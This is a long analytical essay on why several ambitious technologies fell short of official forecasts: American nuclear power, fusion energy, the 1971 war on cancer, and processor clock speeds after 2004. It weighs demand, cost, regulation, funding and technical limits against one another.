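In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that American reactors would have a capacity of 825 to 1,500 gigawatts (GW) by 2000. A large reactor supplies about 1 GW. By May 1994 the country had 99 GW, and that figure hardly changed over the rest of the decade.

Official forecasts fell long before the Three Mile Island accident, which people usually blame for the industry's decline. In December 1974 the AEC still expected 850 to 1,400 GW, as Goodman and Krymm report in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. The agency that took over its forecasting cut the lowest figure to 625 GW in 1975, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In May 1979, two months after the accident, the General Accounting Office (GAO, 1979), which audits the government for Congress, projected 340 GW on the assumption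 that the accident would make no difference. Two thirds of the fall from the bottom of the 1972 range to 99 GW had already happened.

Many of these forecasts relied on past trends. *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) reviewed 21 energy forecasts and found that most of the methods used some form of extrapolation. Electricity use had grown by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984), a study for Congress, reported that most power companies simply extended that trend, without considering economic growth or how customers would respond to prices.

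Electricity use grew by only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. At that rate it would have multiplied by 2.1 over the 28 years from 1972 to 2000, compared with 6.8 at 7.1 percent a year. If nuclear power had kept the share of supply that the AEC expected, the slower growth alone would have cut the forecast to between 250 and 450 GW. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because the AEC may have allowed for some slowdown. Slower demand growth can still explain most of the shortfall, but not why the total stopped at 99 GW.

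### Cancelled orders

Power companies cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983. They cancelled about 110 of the 246 GW they had ever ordered. They had good reason to cut back, because spare capacity at peak demand rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to 33 percent in 1982, despite the cancellations.

Coal plants served the same customers and faced the same slowdown, but companies cancelled fewer than half as many coal units as nuclear ones. They still planned to complete 43 GW of coal plants between 1988 and 1991, but only 11 GW of nuclear plants. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the difference mainly to cost. After inflation, the cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold from plants completed in 1971 to those due in the 1980s, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled. Coal plants also took about five years to build throughout the 1970s, so a company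 could wait longer than with a nuclear plant before deciding whether it needed one.

Cost and demand also affected each other. After falling for 20 years, inflation-adjusted electricity prices rose by about 4 percent a year from 1970 to 1982. More expensive fuel and power stations both contributed to the rise. Higher prices encouraged customers to use less electricity, so rising costs caused some of the fall in demand.

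The boom in orders had also depended on cost estimates that turned out to be too low. Manufacturers sold some early reactors at a fixed price and lost money on them. Later buyers paid the actual cost, which they had badly underestimated. The table uses cost figures from Gielecki and Hewlett, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt, excluding interest.

| Construction began | First estimate | Estimate when half built | Final cost |
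|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $414 | $623 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $683 | $1,407 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $1,132 | $2,346 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $1,065 | $2,132 |

A company that ordered a reactor in 1970 was willing to pay about $400 per kilowatt, which is weak evidence that it would have paid $1,400. Orders from the boom years therefore overstate the demand for reactors at their real cost, much as airlines' reservations overstated the demand for Concorde.

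### Rules before and after Three Mile Island

In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to examine the environmental effects of each reactor it licensed. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged control cables and led to stricter safety requirements. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, responded with more rules. Several plants had to shut down until their owners could show that the plants complied with the rules, and others had to change their equipment.

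Costs had already risen steeply before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1982 dollars and excluding interest, a typical plant completed in 1971 cost $430 per kilowatt, and one completed in 1978 cost $1,020. The median for plants due between 1983 and 1987 was $1,725. Costs rose by a factor of 2.4 before the accident and by a further factor of 1.7 after it. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, also point out that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident.

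Some of the early increase also came from regulation. A typical plant used about 2,000 feet of cable per megawatt in 1971 and about 5,000 in the early 1980s. Builders replaced simple pipe supports costing a few hundred dollars with shock absorbers costing many thousands, to protect the pipes from earthquakes. Structural steel for a nuclear plant came to cost two to three times as much as steel of the same quality for other buildings, almost entirely because of inspections and paperwork.

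However, national rules cannot explain why plants built at the same time differed so much in cost. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, while Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina cost $840. Among plants of that generation, costs fell by 8 to 10 percent for each site a company had previously developed. Costs were also 30 to 40 percent higher in the Northeast, where wages were higher and winters shortened the building season. Experienced companies evidently handled the same regulator much better than inexperienced ones.

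The rules also had benefits. They made owners pay to reduce the danger that an accident poses to people nearby. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from 7.4 per reactor in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. Reactors later became more reliable as well, producing 57 percent of their maximum output in 1987 and 71 percent in 1992. This increase added as much electricity as about 24 GW of new reactors would have produced at the 1987 rate.

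But the additional staff made reactors expensive to run. The average plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990. By 1992 nuclear plants cost about as much to run as plants burning fossil fuels, so low running costs no longer justified their high construction costs.

### How opposition turns into cost

Opponents of the American supersonic airliner persuaded Congress to stop paying for it. Reactors had many private and public buyers, so their opponents had more effect through courts, regulators and local governments than through Congress. Gielecki and Hewlett attribute the stricter rules partly to public pressure and partly to engineering problems in a still-maturing technology. Opposition could raise the cost of a reactor without any vote to cancel it.

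Delay is the simplest way this happens, because a company must pay interest on the money it has spent before it can sell any electricity. Suppose a plant costs *C* before interest, the builder spends that sum evenly over *n* years, and the interest rate after inflation is *r*. If each year's spending falls in the middle of the year, the cost on opening day is

(*C*/*n*) × √(1 + *r*) × ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1)/*r*.

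The table applies this to a hypothetical plant that costs $5 billion before interest. In the last column, the company finishes building in five years and then waits another five for permission to open.

| Interest rate | Built in five years | Built in ten years | Built in five, opened after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $5.5 billion | $6.1 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 8% | $6.1 billion | $7.5 billion | $9.0 billion |
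| 12% | $6.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $11.8 billion |

At 8 percent interest, taking ten years to build a plant instead of five adds 23 percent to the total cost. A five-year delay at the end adds twice as much, because the company has by then borrowed the full amount. The owner of the Shoreham plant faced a delay at the end after local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the company agreed to close the finished plant, which never went into commercial operation.

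Interest still explains only a small part of the rising cost of American reactors, because the fivefold increase does not include it. Redesign matters more, since workers may have to tear out finished parts and the company has to keep paying supervisors and engineers while they wait for new drawings. If new rules make the hypothetical plant take ten years and raise the cost of the work by half, the total at 8 percent interest goes from $6.1 billion to $11.3 billion.

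Inflation made delays look even worse. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a plant that took 12 years to build instead of eight, with inflation at 7 percent and interest at 12 percent. The delay raised the plant's cost by only 10 percent in constant dollars, but by 45 percent in the unadjusted dollars shown in company accounts.

Construction times were rising well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The time from construction permit to operation rose from about 60 months for plants permitted in 1966 to about 80 months for those permitted in 1971. It averaged 120 months for plants permitted from 1971 to 1974, though many of these were still unfinished when the accident happened. Some companies also slowed construction deliberately because they no longer needed the electricity soon. Plants with long deliberate delays took about ten months longer than those without, so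 weak demand directly explains only a small part of the increase.

### Regulation, productivity and design

Data from other countries support the most optimistic view of nuclear costs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all reactors ever built. Overnight costs exclude interest, as if each plant were built in a single night. These costs rose quickly in the United States and more slowly in many other countries, and they fell in South Korea. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

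Their data include American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that these had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors completed earlier and took 2.2 times as long to build. He takes this as evidence that changing the rules during construction was the main problem. The comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect, because costs were already rising, so the later plants would have been more expensive even without it.

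Koomey and colleagues object that leaving out interest hides the cost of slow construction. In the invented example, the five-year and ten-year plants have the same overnight cost, although their owners pay very different amounts. Overnight cost is a reasonable measure for studying how efficiently people build, but a company deciding whether to order a reactor needs the total including interest. Koomey and colleagues also argue that the French figures omit €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, and that costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country in the sample.

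South Korea is the exception, but its figures come from the country's nuclear utility and have not been independently audited. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused trends in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs, but this doesn't resolve the doubt about the Korean data. Since 1990, South Korea has built its reactors faster than the global median, and faster construction usually goes with lower cost, so the reported decline in Korean costs is plausible, though its size is uncertain. One country's experience cannot show that the United States would have had the same result under milder rules.

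Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied the causes of rising costs at American plants in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They first tested for an experience curve, the regular fall of unit cost as cumulative production grows. Across 107 plants, cost more than doubled with each doubling of the cumulative capacity built. Costs also rose within each of the four most widely used standard designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Rules and working conditions were changing at the same time, so these increases do not show that practice made builders worse. The savings that experienced companies made show that people did learn, but other changes raised costs by more than learning reduced them.

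Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one common design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. The reactor model had stayed the same, but far more people were planning, checking and correcting the work. A government database compiled at the time lists the rapid growth of safety rules as a cause, along with designs that changed during construction, poor preparation and low morale.

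The study separates the causes of rising costs only for the materials and labour used in the containment building, the steel and concrete shell meant to keep radioactive material inside during an accident. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

| Cause | Approximate share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site | 30% |
| Other losses of productivity on site | 40% |
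| Research and changes in design | 30% |

The second figure is what remains after subtracting the others. Without the first cause, the building would still have cost at least 1.7 times as much in 2017 as in 1976. But 30 percent is a low estimate for safety as a whole, because some of the design changes were also meant to improve safety. For example, a newer reactor, the AP1000, can cool itself in an emergency without an operator, which required a free-standing steel shell five times as thick as the old one. Eash-Gates and colleagues also counted the slowdown from stricter quality standards under research and design. The containment building accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the shares may differ for the rest of the plant.

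Lost productivity is easier to confirm for whole sites. The rate at which workers installed steel and concrete fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in American construction generally, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980. In a survey, workers at nuclear sites could not work productively for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. Missing tools and materials accounted for about a quarter of the lost time, and better management could have prevented much of that, whatever the rules were.

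The evidence suggests that regulation caused much of the rise in reactor costs, especially for plants that were half finished in 1979. But there is little evidence that loosening regulation alone would have made reactors cheap again. No physical limit prevented companies from building more of them, but workers had to assemble each plant on its own site, and American companies never became reliably good at this.

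### New money since 2000

After the long pause, companies began building two pairs of AP1000 reactors, which are a useful test of what new funding can do. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The estimated price of Vogtle in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020, or about $11,000 per kilowatt. Workers at the two sites placed concrete at an eighth to a thirteenth of the speed that industry guidelines assumed. Vogtle's two reactors finally opened in 2023 and 2024.

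AI data centres have since brought in customers that can pay more and want power at all hours. Some of their purchases add no reactors. In June 2025, for example, Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois, which was already running. Such a contract may keep a plant open or pay for small improvements, but it does not show whether anyone can build a new one.

Other contracts aim to reopen closed reactors. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar agreement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in October 2025. Including the Palisades plant in Michigan, companies were by then planning to restart three reactors with a total capacity of about 2.2 GW. Demand is clearly the main thing that changed, since the reactors already existed. But 2.2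 GW is about a tenth of what power companies ordered in an average year of the old boom.

The government has much larger plans. In May 2025, President Trump set a goal of having ten large new reactors under construction by 2030. That October, his administration and the owners of Westinghouse, which designed the AP1000, announced a plan for at least $80 billion of new reactors. At Vogtle's estimated price in 2020, that sum would buy about 7 GW. Meeting the 2030 goal would mean starting about two large reactors a year, compared with the 23 that companies once ordered in a single year.

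Money alone has not restored the old pace. During the long pause, American manufacturers lost much of their capacity to make reactors. New orders will take years to show whether costs can fall. Even if a reactor that received its construction permit at the end of 2026 were built as quickly as those of the late 1960s, it would not open until the end of 2031. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that more automated construction could make a containment building about a third cheaper than in 2017, but still 30 percent more expensive than in 1976.

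## Fusion power and the war on cancer

Reactors, airliners and Moon rockets all worked before customers or governments stopped paying for more of them. But nobody had built a fusion power station or found a general cure for cancer when the American government made both national goals in the 1970s. It achieved neither by the dates officials and campaigners had named.

### What a fusion reactor must achieve

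Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It needs to be heated to about 100 million °C, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. The plasma would cool at once if it touched a wall, so most experiments hold it with magnets, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

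Heat alone is not enough. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain the Lawson criterion, which relates a plasma's energy gain to its density *n*, its temperature *T* and the time *τ* for which it holds its heat. A cubic metre of plasma contains about 3*nT* of energy and loses 3*nT*/*τ* every second. Fusion releases *n*²*sE*/4 in the same second, where *s* measures how readily the nuclei react and *E* is the energy of one reaction. A fifth of that energy stays in the plasma, and neutrons carry off the rest. If *Q* is the ratio of fusion power to the heating power supplied from outside, the gains balance the losses when

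*nTτ* = 12*T*²/(*sE*(1/5 + 1/*Q*)).

Between about 10 and 20 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or roughly 120 to 230 million degrees, *s* grows almost as fast as *T*². The two nearly cancel, so *Q* depends mainly on the product *nTτ*, which physicists call the triple product. In this simple model, a plasma that stays hot without outside heating needs a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. A gain of 10 requires two thirds of that, and breaking even (*Q* = 1) requires a sixth. Real tokamaks also lose energy as radiation and are cooler at the edge, so they need about 10²¹ keV s/m³ to break even.

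Breaking even in this sense is still far from running a power station, because *Q* excludes the electricity that the magnets, lasers and pumps consume. Rowberg (2000) says in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* that an operating reactor will need a *Q* above 10.

### The plan of 1976

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) ran American fusion research in the mid-1970s. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) tied the date of a demonstration reactor to five levels of funding, called Logics.

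| Logic | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic IV would have been 12 years faster than Logic II, and it would have cost less because the laboratories would have had fewer years of running costs to cover. A small annual budget also raised the total cost of the hypothetical lunar programme.

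ERDA treated Logic III as its reference case. The next table compares it with the money Congress provided, using Rowberg's figures and inflation adjustment.

| Financial year | Logic III, in 1978 dollars | Actual, in 1978 dollars | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $325 million | 79% |
| 1982 | $755 million | $322 million | 43% |
| 1986 | $794 million | $231 million | 29% |
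| 1990 | $746 million | $173 million | 23% |
| 1994 | $1,030 million | $161 million | 16% |
| 1998 | $654 million | $99 million | 15% |

Over the whole period from 1978 to 1998, the programme received about $4.5 billion, or 29 percent of what Logic III required.

### Starved of money

Many fusion researchers think these figures explain why there is no reactor. ERDA had warned that a programme funded at an arbitrary level might never produce one, and Congress then funded the programme at a level that had little to do with the plan. In 1980 Congress passed a law setting 2000 as the date for a demonstration reactor, but never appropriated the money to meet it.

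Demand for fusion came largely from the energy crisis. The annual fusion budget rose from $40 million to $312 million between the financial years 1973 and 1977. The Department of Energy (1985) acknowledged that fusion was less urgent once the energy situation had changed. In 1988 Congress refused construction money for an experiment meant to reach ignition, the point at which a plasma heats itself. It cut the whole programme's budget by about a third for 1996.

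The history of the triple product also fits this explanation. These are some of the record-setting tokamaks listed in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025).

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
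| 1991 | JET, Europe | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The triple product rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years, but no tokamak has beaten the record set in 1995. Progress in fusion has depended on ever larger machines, and governments stopped starting new ones. JET, the Joint European Torus in England, began work in 1983 and was still the best machine available for deuterium and tritium four decades later. It released 59 megajoules of fusion energy in one pulse in 2021 and 69 in 2023, both records at the time, but its gain, *Q*, was only 0.33 and 0.37. Its operators were preparing for a larger successor, not trying to raise the gain.

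### What money would not have fixed

The plateau after 1995 is good evidence that money limited progress from then on, but weaker evidence that Logic III would have worked. Growth had already slowed from a doubling every 14 months between 1969 and 1984 to one every four years between 1984 and 1995, and governments had agreed in the 1970s to pay for the machines that set records in those later years.

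The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton is the fairest test of the plan, because it was the one large step that Congress funded. ERDA expected it to start in mid-1981, and Congress expected it to break even. It started at the end of 1982, first burned a full mixture of deuterium and tritium in 1993, and reached a *Q* of about 0.3. Its record triple product overstates its performance, because its ions were above 40 keV, where the product needed for a given gain is more than twice its minimum. The best tokamak result is still JET's *Q* of about 0.6, from 1997.

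The programme fell short of the plan even at equal spending. By 1998 it had received $4.5 billion, the amount Logic III would have supplied by 1985. ERDA expected to have finished TFTR's successor by 1985, either to test ignition or to serve as a prototype power reactor. By 1998 no successor had got past the design stage. The comparison is a little unfair, since a budget spread over 21 years loses more to wages and upkeep than one spent in eight, but it suggests that the plan overestimated what a given sum would buy.

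The main technical surprise was that plasmas lost heat faster the harder they were heated. In 1976 the ions in tokamaks reached 0.5 to 1.5 keV, and a reactor needed about 10 keV. Beams of fast atoms were supposed to close the gap. ERDA knew that plasmas might behave differently at higher temperatures and listed the question among its major problems. In the early 1980s experimenters found that the energy confinement time, *τ*, fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the heating power. Quadrupling the power therefore halved *τ* and only doubled the energy in the plasma. The triple product, which is proportional to that energy multiplied by *τ*, did not improve.

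German physicists found a partial solution in 1982, when a plasma in their ASDEX tokamak unexpectedly entered a state that held its heat about twice as long. No one could have scheduled that discovery. Under Logic III, officials would have decided in 1979 whether to build TFTR's successor, before either finding and two years before TFTR was due to run. Extra money might have revealed the problem sooner, but it might also have paid for a very large machine of the wrong size.

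ERDA allowed for setbacks, but its pessimistic case for tokamaks under Logic III still had a demonstration reactor running in 2005, only seven years late. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) aimed for a demonstration plant by 2025, so over 14 years the target had moved back by 27 years. Dates had also slipped when money was plentiful. In 1974, with the budget growing by more than 40 percent, officials moved their estimate from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s.

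These delays affected the funding. Rowberg thinks Congress's attitude changed in the 1980s, when it realised a commercial plant was several decades away. Technical difficulty and weak demand are therefore hard to separate here too, because a politician who would pay for a reactor in 20 years may not pay for one in 50. American budgets alone also give an exaggerated picture of the funding shortage. The United States accounted for only about a third of the world's effort in 1976, and by 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were considerably larger than the American one, though neither had produced a reactor.

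With Logic III's budget, physicists could probably have built a machine able to test ignition before 2000. A demonstration reactor by 1998 was much less likely, because three more machines had to succeed after TFTR, each depending on results from the one before.

### Two projects that kept their funding

ITER, the larger successor that JET was used to prepare for, is under construction in France and is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power it receives. Its members, including the European Union, the United States, China and Russia, agreed in 2006 to build it. Libertatea's *Cel mai mare reactor termonuclear din Europa se folosește de expertiză rusească* reports that it was originally due for completion in 2016 and that its cost has reached $32.4 billion. According to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*,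 research is now due to begin in 2034, and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

ITER's recent delays came from faults in building the reactor, not from plasma physics. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) reports that tests in 2021 found leaks in a shield that protects the magnets from heat. Chlorine left over from silver-plating had combined with stress from bending and welding to crack the cooling pipes. Engineers had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lift out a section of the reactor already installed. The members have made such problems worse by the way they share the work. Each wanted to make important parts, so six of them manufacture the magnets in parallel. ITER's sponsors were willing to pay, but they wanted experience and contracts at home as well as a reactor.

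Assembly has gone better lately. Workers lowered the sixth of nine sections into place in July 2026, almost six months early, and the last major piece of the core arrived in October.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which fires lasers at fuel pellets, is funded mainly to help the government maintain nuclear weapons without testing them, rather than to develop fusion power. It opened in 2009, and its staff planned to reach ignition by 2012. They succeeded on 5 December 2022, when a pellet released 1.5 times the energy that the lasers had delivered to the target, making this the first controlled fusion experiment to break even. By April 2025 that ratio had reached 4.13.

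NIF's facilities were complete and its funding continued, so its ten-year delay is one of the clearest signs that fusion physics was harder than planners thought. Its success also shows that persistent funding can eventually produce results. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and the best shot released under 9 megajoules. A power station would need far more efficient lasers and perhaps ten shots a second. NIF's shots last less than a nanosecond and come hours or days apart.

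### Private money

Private investors have recently supplied some of the money that governments withheld. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) puts the total at $14.24 billion over six years. That is about a fifth of the roughly $70 billion that Logic III would cost in today's money, and it is divided among dozens of companies with competing designs.

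By late 2026 none of them had broken even. SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, is the closest to a direct test. It is designed for a *Q* above 10, well above breakeven. The company has raised $4 billion, and its chief executive said in July that the machine was about 80 percent complete, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. A month later Shankland (2026) wrote for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start "in coming months". Another American company, Helion Energy, announced in February 2026 that it had fused deuterium and tritium at 150 million degrees, a first for a private firm.

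SPARC relies on an invention that did not exist in 1976, so it does not show what Logic III's money could have done. The pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so doubling the field allows 16 times the power from the same volume. SPARC gets its strong field from high-temperature superconductors, which two IBM researchers discovered in 1986 while searching for metal oxides that superconduct at higher temperatures. Reviewers of the early design worried mainly about whether anyone could build such magnets. The company tested a large one in 2021 and raised $1.8 billion soon afterwards, so in this case the technical result brought in the money.

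Forecasts from the fusion industry deserve some caution, because companies that need investors have a reason to be hopeful. But the date they predict has not yet moved. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71 percent of companies surveyed expect commercial electricity from fusion by the 2030s. In 2021, just over two thirds gave the same decade.

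### The National Cancer Act

Fusion was short of money for most of its history, so its failures can always be blamed on that, but cancer research did not have this problem. In December 1969 campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who thought the only things lacking were the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon programme. In 1970 Congress resolved that the conquest of cancer should be a national crusade, to be completed by 1976, the country's bicentenary.

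In January 1971 Nixon took up the comparison with the Moon programme, which he was then cutting, and that December he signed the National Cancer Act. The law gave the National Cancer Institute more independence, let it submit its budget directly to the president, and authorized about $1.6 billion over three years. The institute's budget rose from $233 million in 1971 to about $760 million in 1976, more than doubling after inflation. It has since grown to $7.2 billion, about four times the 1971 figure in constant dollars.

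Some scientists objected at the time. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The institute was then spending heavily on a search for viruses that cause human cancer, but most common cancers turned out not to be caused by viruses. In 1976 researchers in San Francisco showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in the bird's own cells. This helped establish that cancers arise from damage to a cell's own genes and are many diseases with different mutations.

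The cancer death rate had not fallen by 1976. Adjusted for the ageing of the population, it rose from about 199 per 100,000 Americans in 1971 to 215 in 1991. In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that decades of effort aimed mainly at treatment had been a qualified failure, and that more of the money should go to prevention. After 1991 the rate fell by about a third, to roughly 142 in 2022.

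Much of that fall came from people giving up smoking or never starting, which laboratory research could encourage but not bring about by itself. A Moon landing, as Logsdon noted, required no such change in people's behaviour. Earlier detection and better treatment also helped, and the 1971 act deserves some credit for the treatments because it funded much basic biology. Imatinib, a pill that made one fatal form of leukaemia manageable, reached patients in 2001, some 40 years after researchers first saw the chromosome defect behind the disease. Funding may have shortened that interval, but it did not reduce it to five years.

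Results also varied from one cancer to another. By 1971 doctors could already put most children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia into remission with combinations of drugs, and they had begun to cure some. They improved the doses and combinations through successive trials, and five-year survival rose from below 10 percent in the early 1960s to about 90 percent. Doctors had no comparable treatment for pancreatic cancer, and its five-year survival is still only about 13 percent. The two diseases differed in funding, but also in how well doctors could already treat them in 1971.

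### Nelson's question and the three rules

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Richard Nelson took up the common question of why a country that could land men on the Moon could not give poor children in its cities a decent education. People usually blamed a lack of political will, badly organised agencies or too little government research. Nelson thought each explanation was partly true but left out how unevenly practical knowledge had grown. Engineers knew in 1961 roughly how to get to the Moon, but nobody knew of a reliable way to make poor schools good, and people disagreed about what a good school was.

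In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, turned this into three rules in *Nature* for judging when a technology can solve a social problem:

1. The technology must contain most of the link between cause and effect, so that it works in much the same way whoever uses it.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by clear and largely uncontroversial measures.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

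The main example in *Three rules for technological fixes* contrasts childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Both have large bodies of research behind them, but research has improved vaccination far more. A vaccine protects a child whether or not the nurse is especially skilled, doctors can count the infections, and each new vaccine builds on earlier ones. How well a reading method works depends on the teacher, the class and the home.

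Apollo passes all three rules easily. Fusion passes the first two, since a working reactor would supply electricity to anyone and its output could be measured. It failed the third in 1976, when no machine came within a factor of 100 of the triple product needed to break even. Cancer as a whole had not passed the third rule by 1971, although childhood leukaemia had. Cancer also raises problems with the second rule, because survival rates can rise without anyone living longer. Suppose a tumour will kill a man at 70 whatever doctors do. If they find it when he is 67, he counts as a death within five years, but if a scan finds it when he is 63, he counts as a survivor. Death rates are therefore the better measure.

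One weakness of the rules as a forecasting tool is that the third comes close to meaning that problems are easier once somebody has partly solved them, and a technical core is much easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. In 1976 fusion researchers believed that the tokamak was one, which was reasonable after a 160-fold rise in the triple product in seven years. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz suggest using the rules to screen candidate technologies as one step in a wider selection process, which seems a sensible limit.

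The rules also do not imply that money is wasted where no core exists, because somebody has to pay for the research that creates one. Such research produced both the superconductors and the chicken virus, but its sponsors cannot reasonably demand a date for results. Once a core exists, extra money can pay for larger machines, more trials and several attempts at once, and the time needed becomes easier to predict. If SPARC achieves a gain of 10, fusion will be much closer to having a core than it was in 1976. Engineers would still have to breed tritium, protect the reactor's walls from neutrons and sell electricity at a price customers will pay.

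## Processor speed and the demand for computing

Computer companies have been selling faster machines for decades, whereas nobody can yet buy electricity from a fusion reactor. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose by about a third a year from the mid-1980s until around 2004, when it stalled. The number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip kept doubling about every two years for at least another decade. The same companies made both improvements and sold them to the same customers, so comparing the two trends helps distinguish a technical obstacle from a lack of demand.

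### How clock speeds rose

*CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, compiles data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Clock speeds rose 200-fold between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and its Pentium 4 of the early 2000s. Part of the gain came from smaller transistors, which switch faster. If designers had relied on that alone, processors in about 2012 would have run at only 500 megahertz. They got the rest by splitting the work on each instruction into more stages, like the stations of an assembly line. Each stage took less time, so the clock could run faster. The 80386 had two stages, and the Pentium 4 version called Prescott had more than 30.

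Designers could not keep splitting the work into shorter steps for long. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a clock tick lasted 60 to 90 times as long as a standard circuit took to switch at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 times as long by 2004. Reducing that number further would have used more power and complicated the design without making the processor much faster.

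### Doubling the frequency

Smaller transistors might have kept clock speeds rising, but the chips became too hot. A circuit uses energy mainly when it switches, and its power is proportional to

*CV*²*f*,

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. Doubling the frequency alone doubles the power. If the designer can also cut the voltage by 29 percent, *V*² halves and the power stays the same.

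In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out how to get that voltage cut from smaller transistors. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) calculates the effect on a chip's power. With each new generation of manufacturing, a transistor's dimensions, voltage and capacitance all shrink by 30 percent, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power of the whole chip changes by a factor of 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 × 2, or about 1. Manufacturers could therefore double the number of transistors on a chip and run it faster without producing more heat.

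Two generations double the clock speed. The table applies the formula to a chip that starts at 115 watts, which Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* gives as the rating of a fast Pentium 4 from 2004. The calculation leaves out current that leaks through transistors when they are off.

| Voltage over two generations | Power per circuit | Circuits in the same area | Power of the chip |
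|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 0.25 times | 4 times | 115 W |
| Falls by 28% | 0.52 times | 4 times | 240 W |
| Stays the same | 1 times | 4 times | 460 W |

According to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), voltage fell by about 15 percent per generation instead of 30, so the middle row is closest to what happened. The National Research Council puts the limit for cooling a chip with air at about 130 watts. Leaving out the extra circuits would not have solved the heat problem, because with no voltage cut, the original number of circuits would still produce 115 watts in a quarter of the area.

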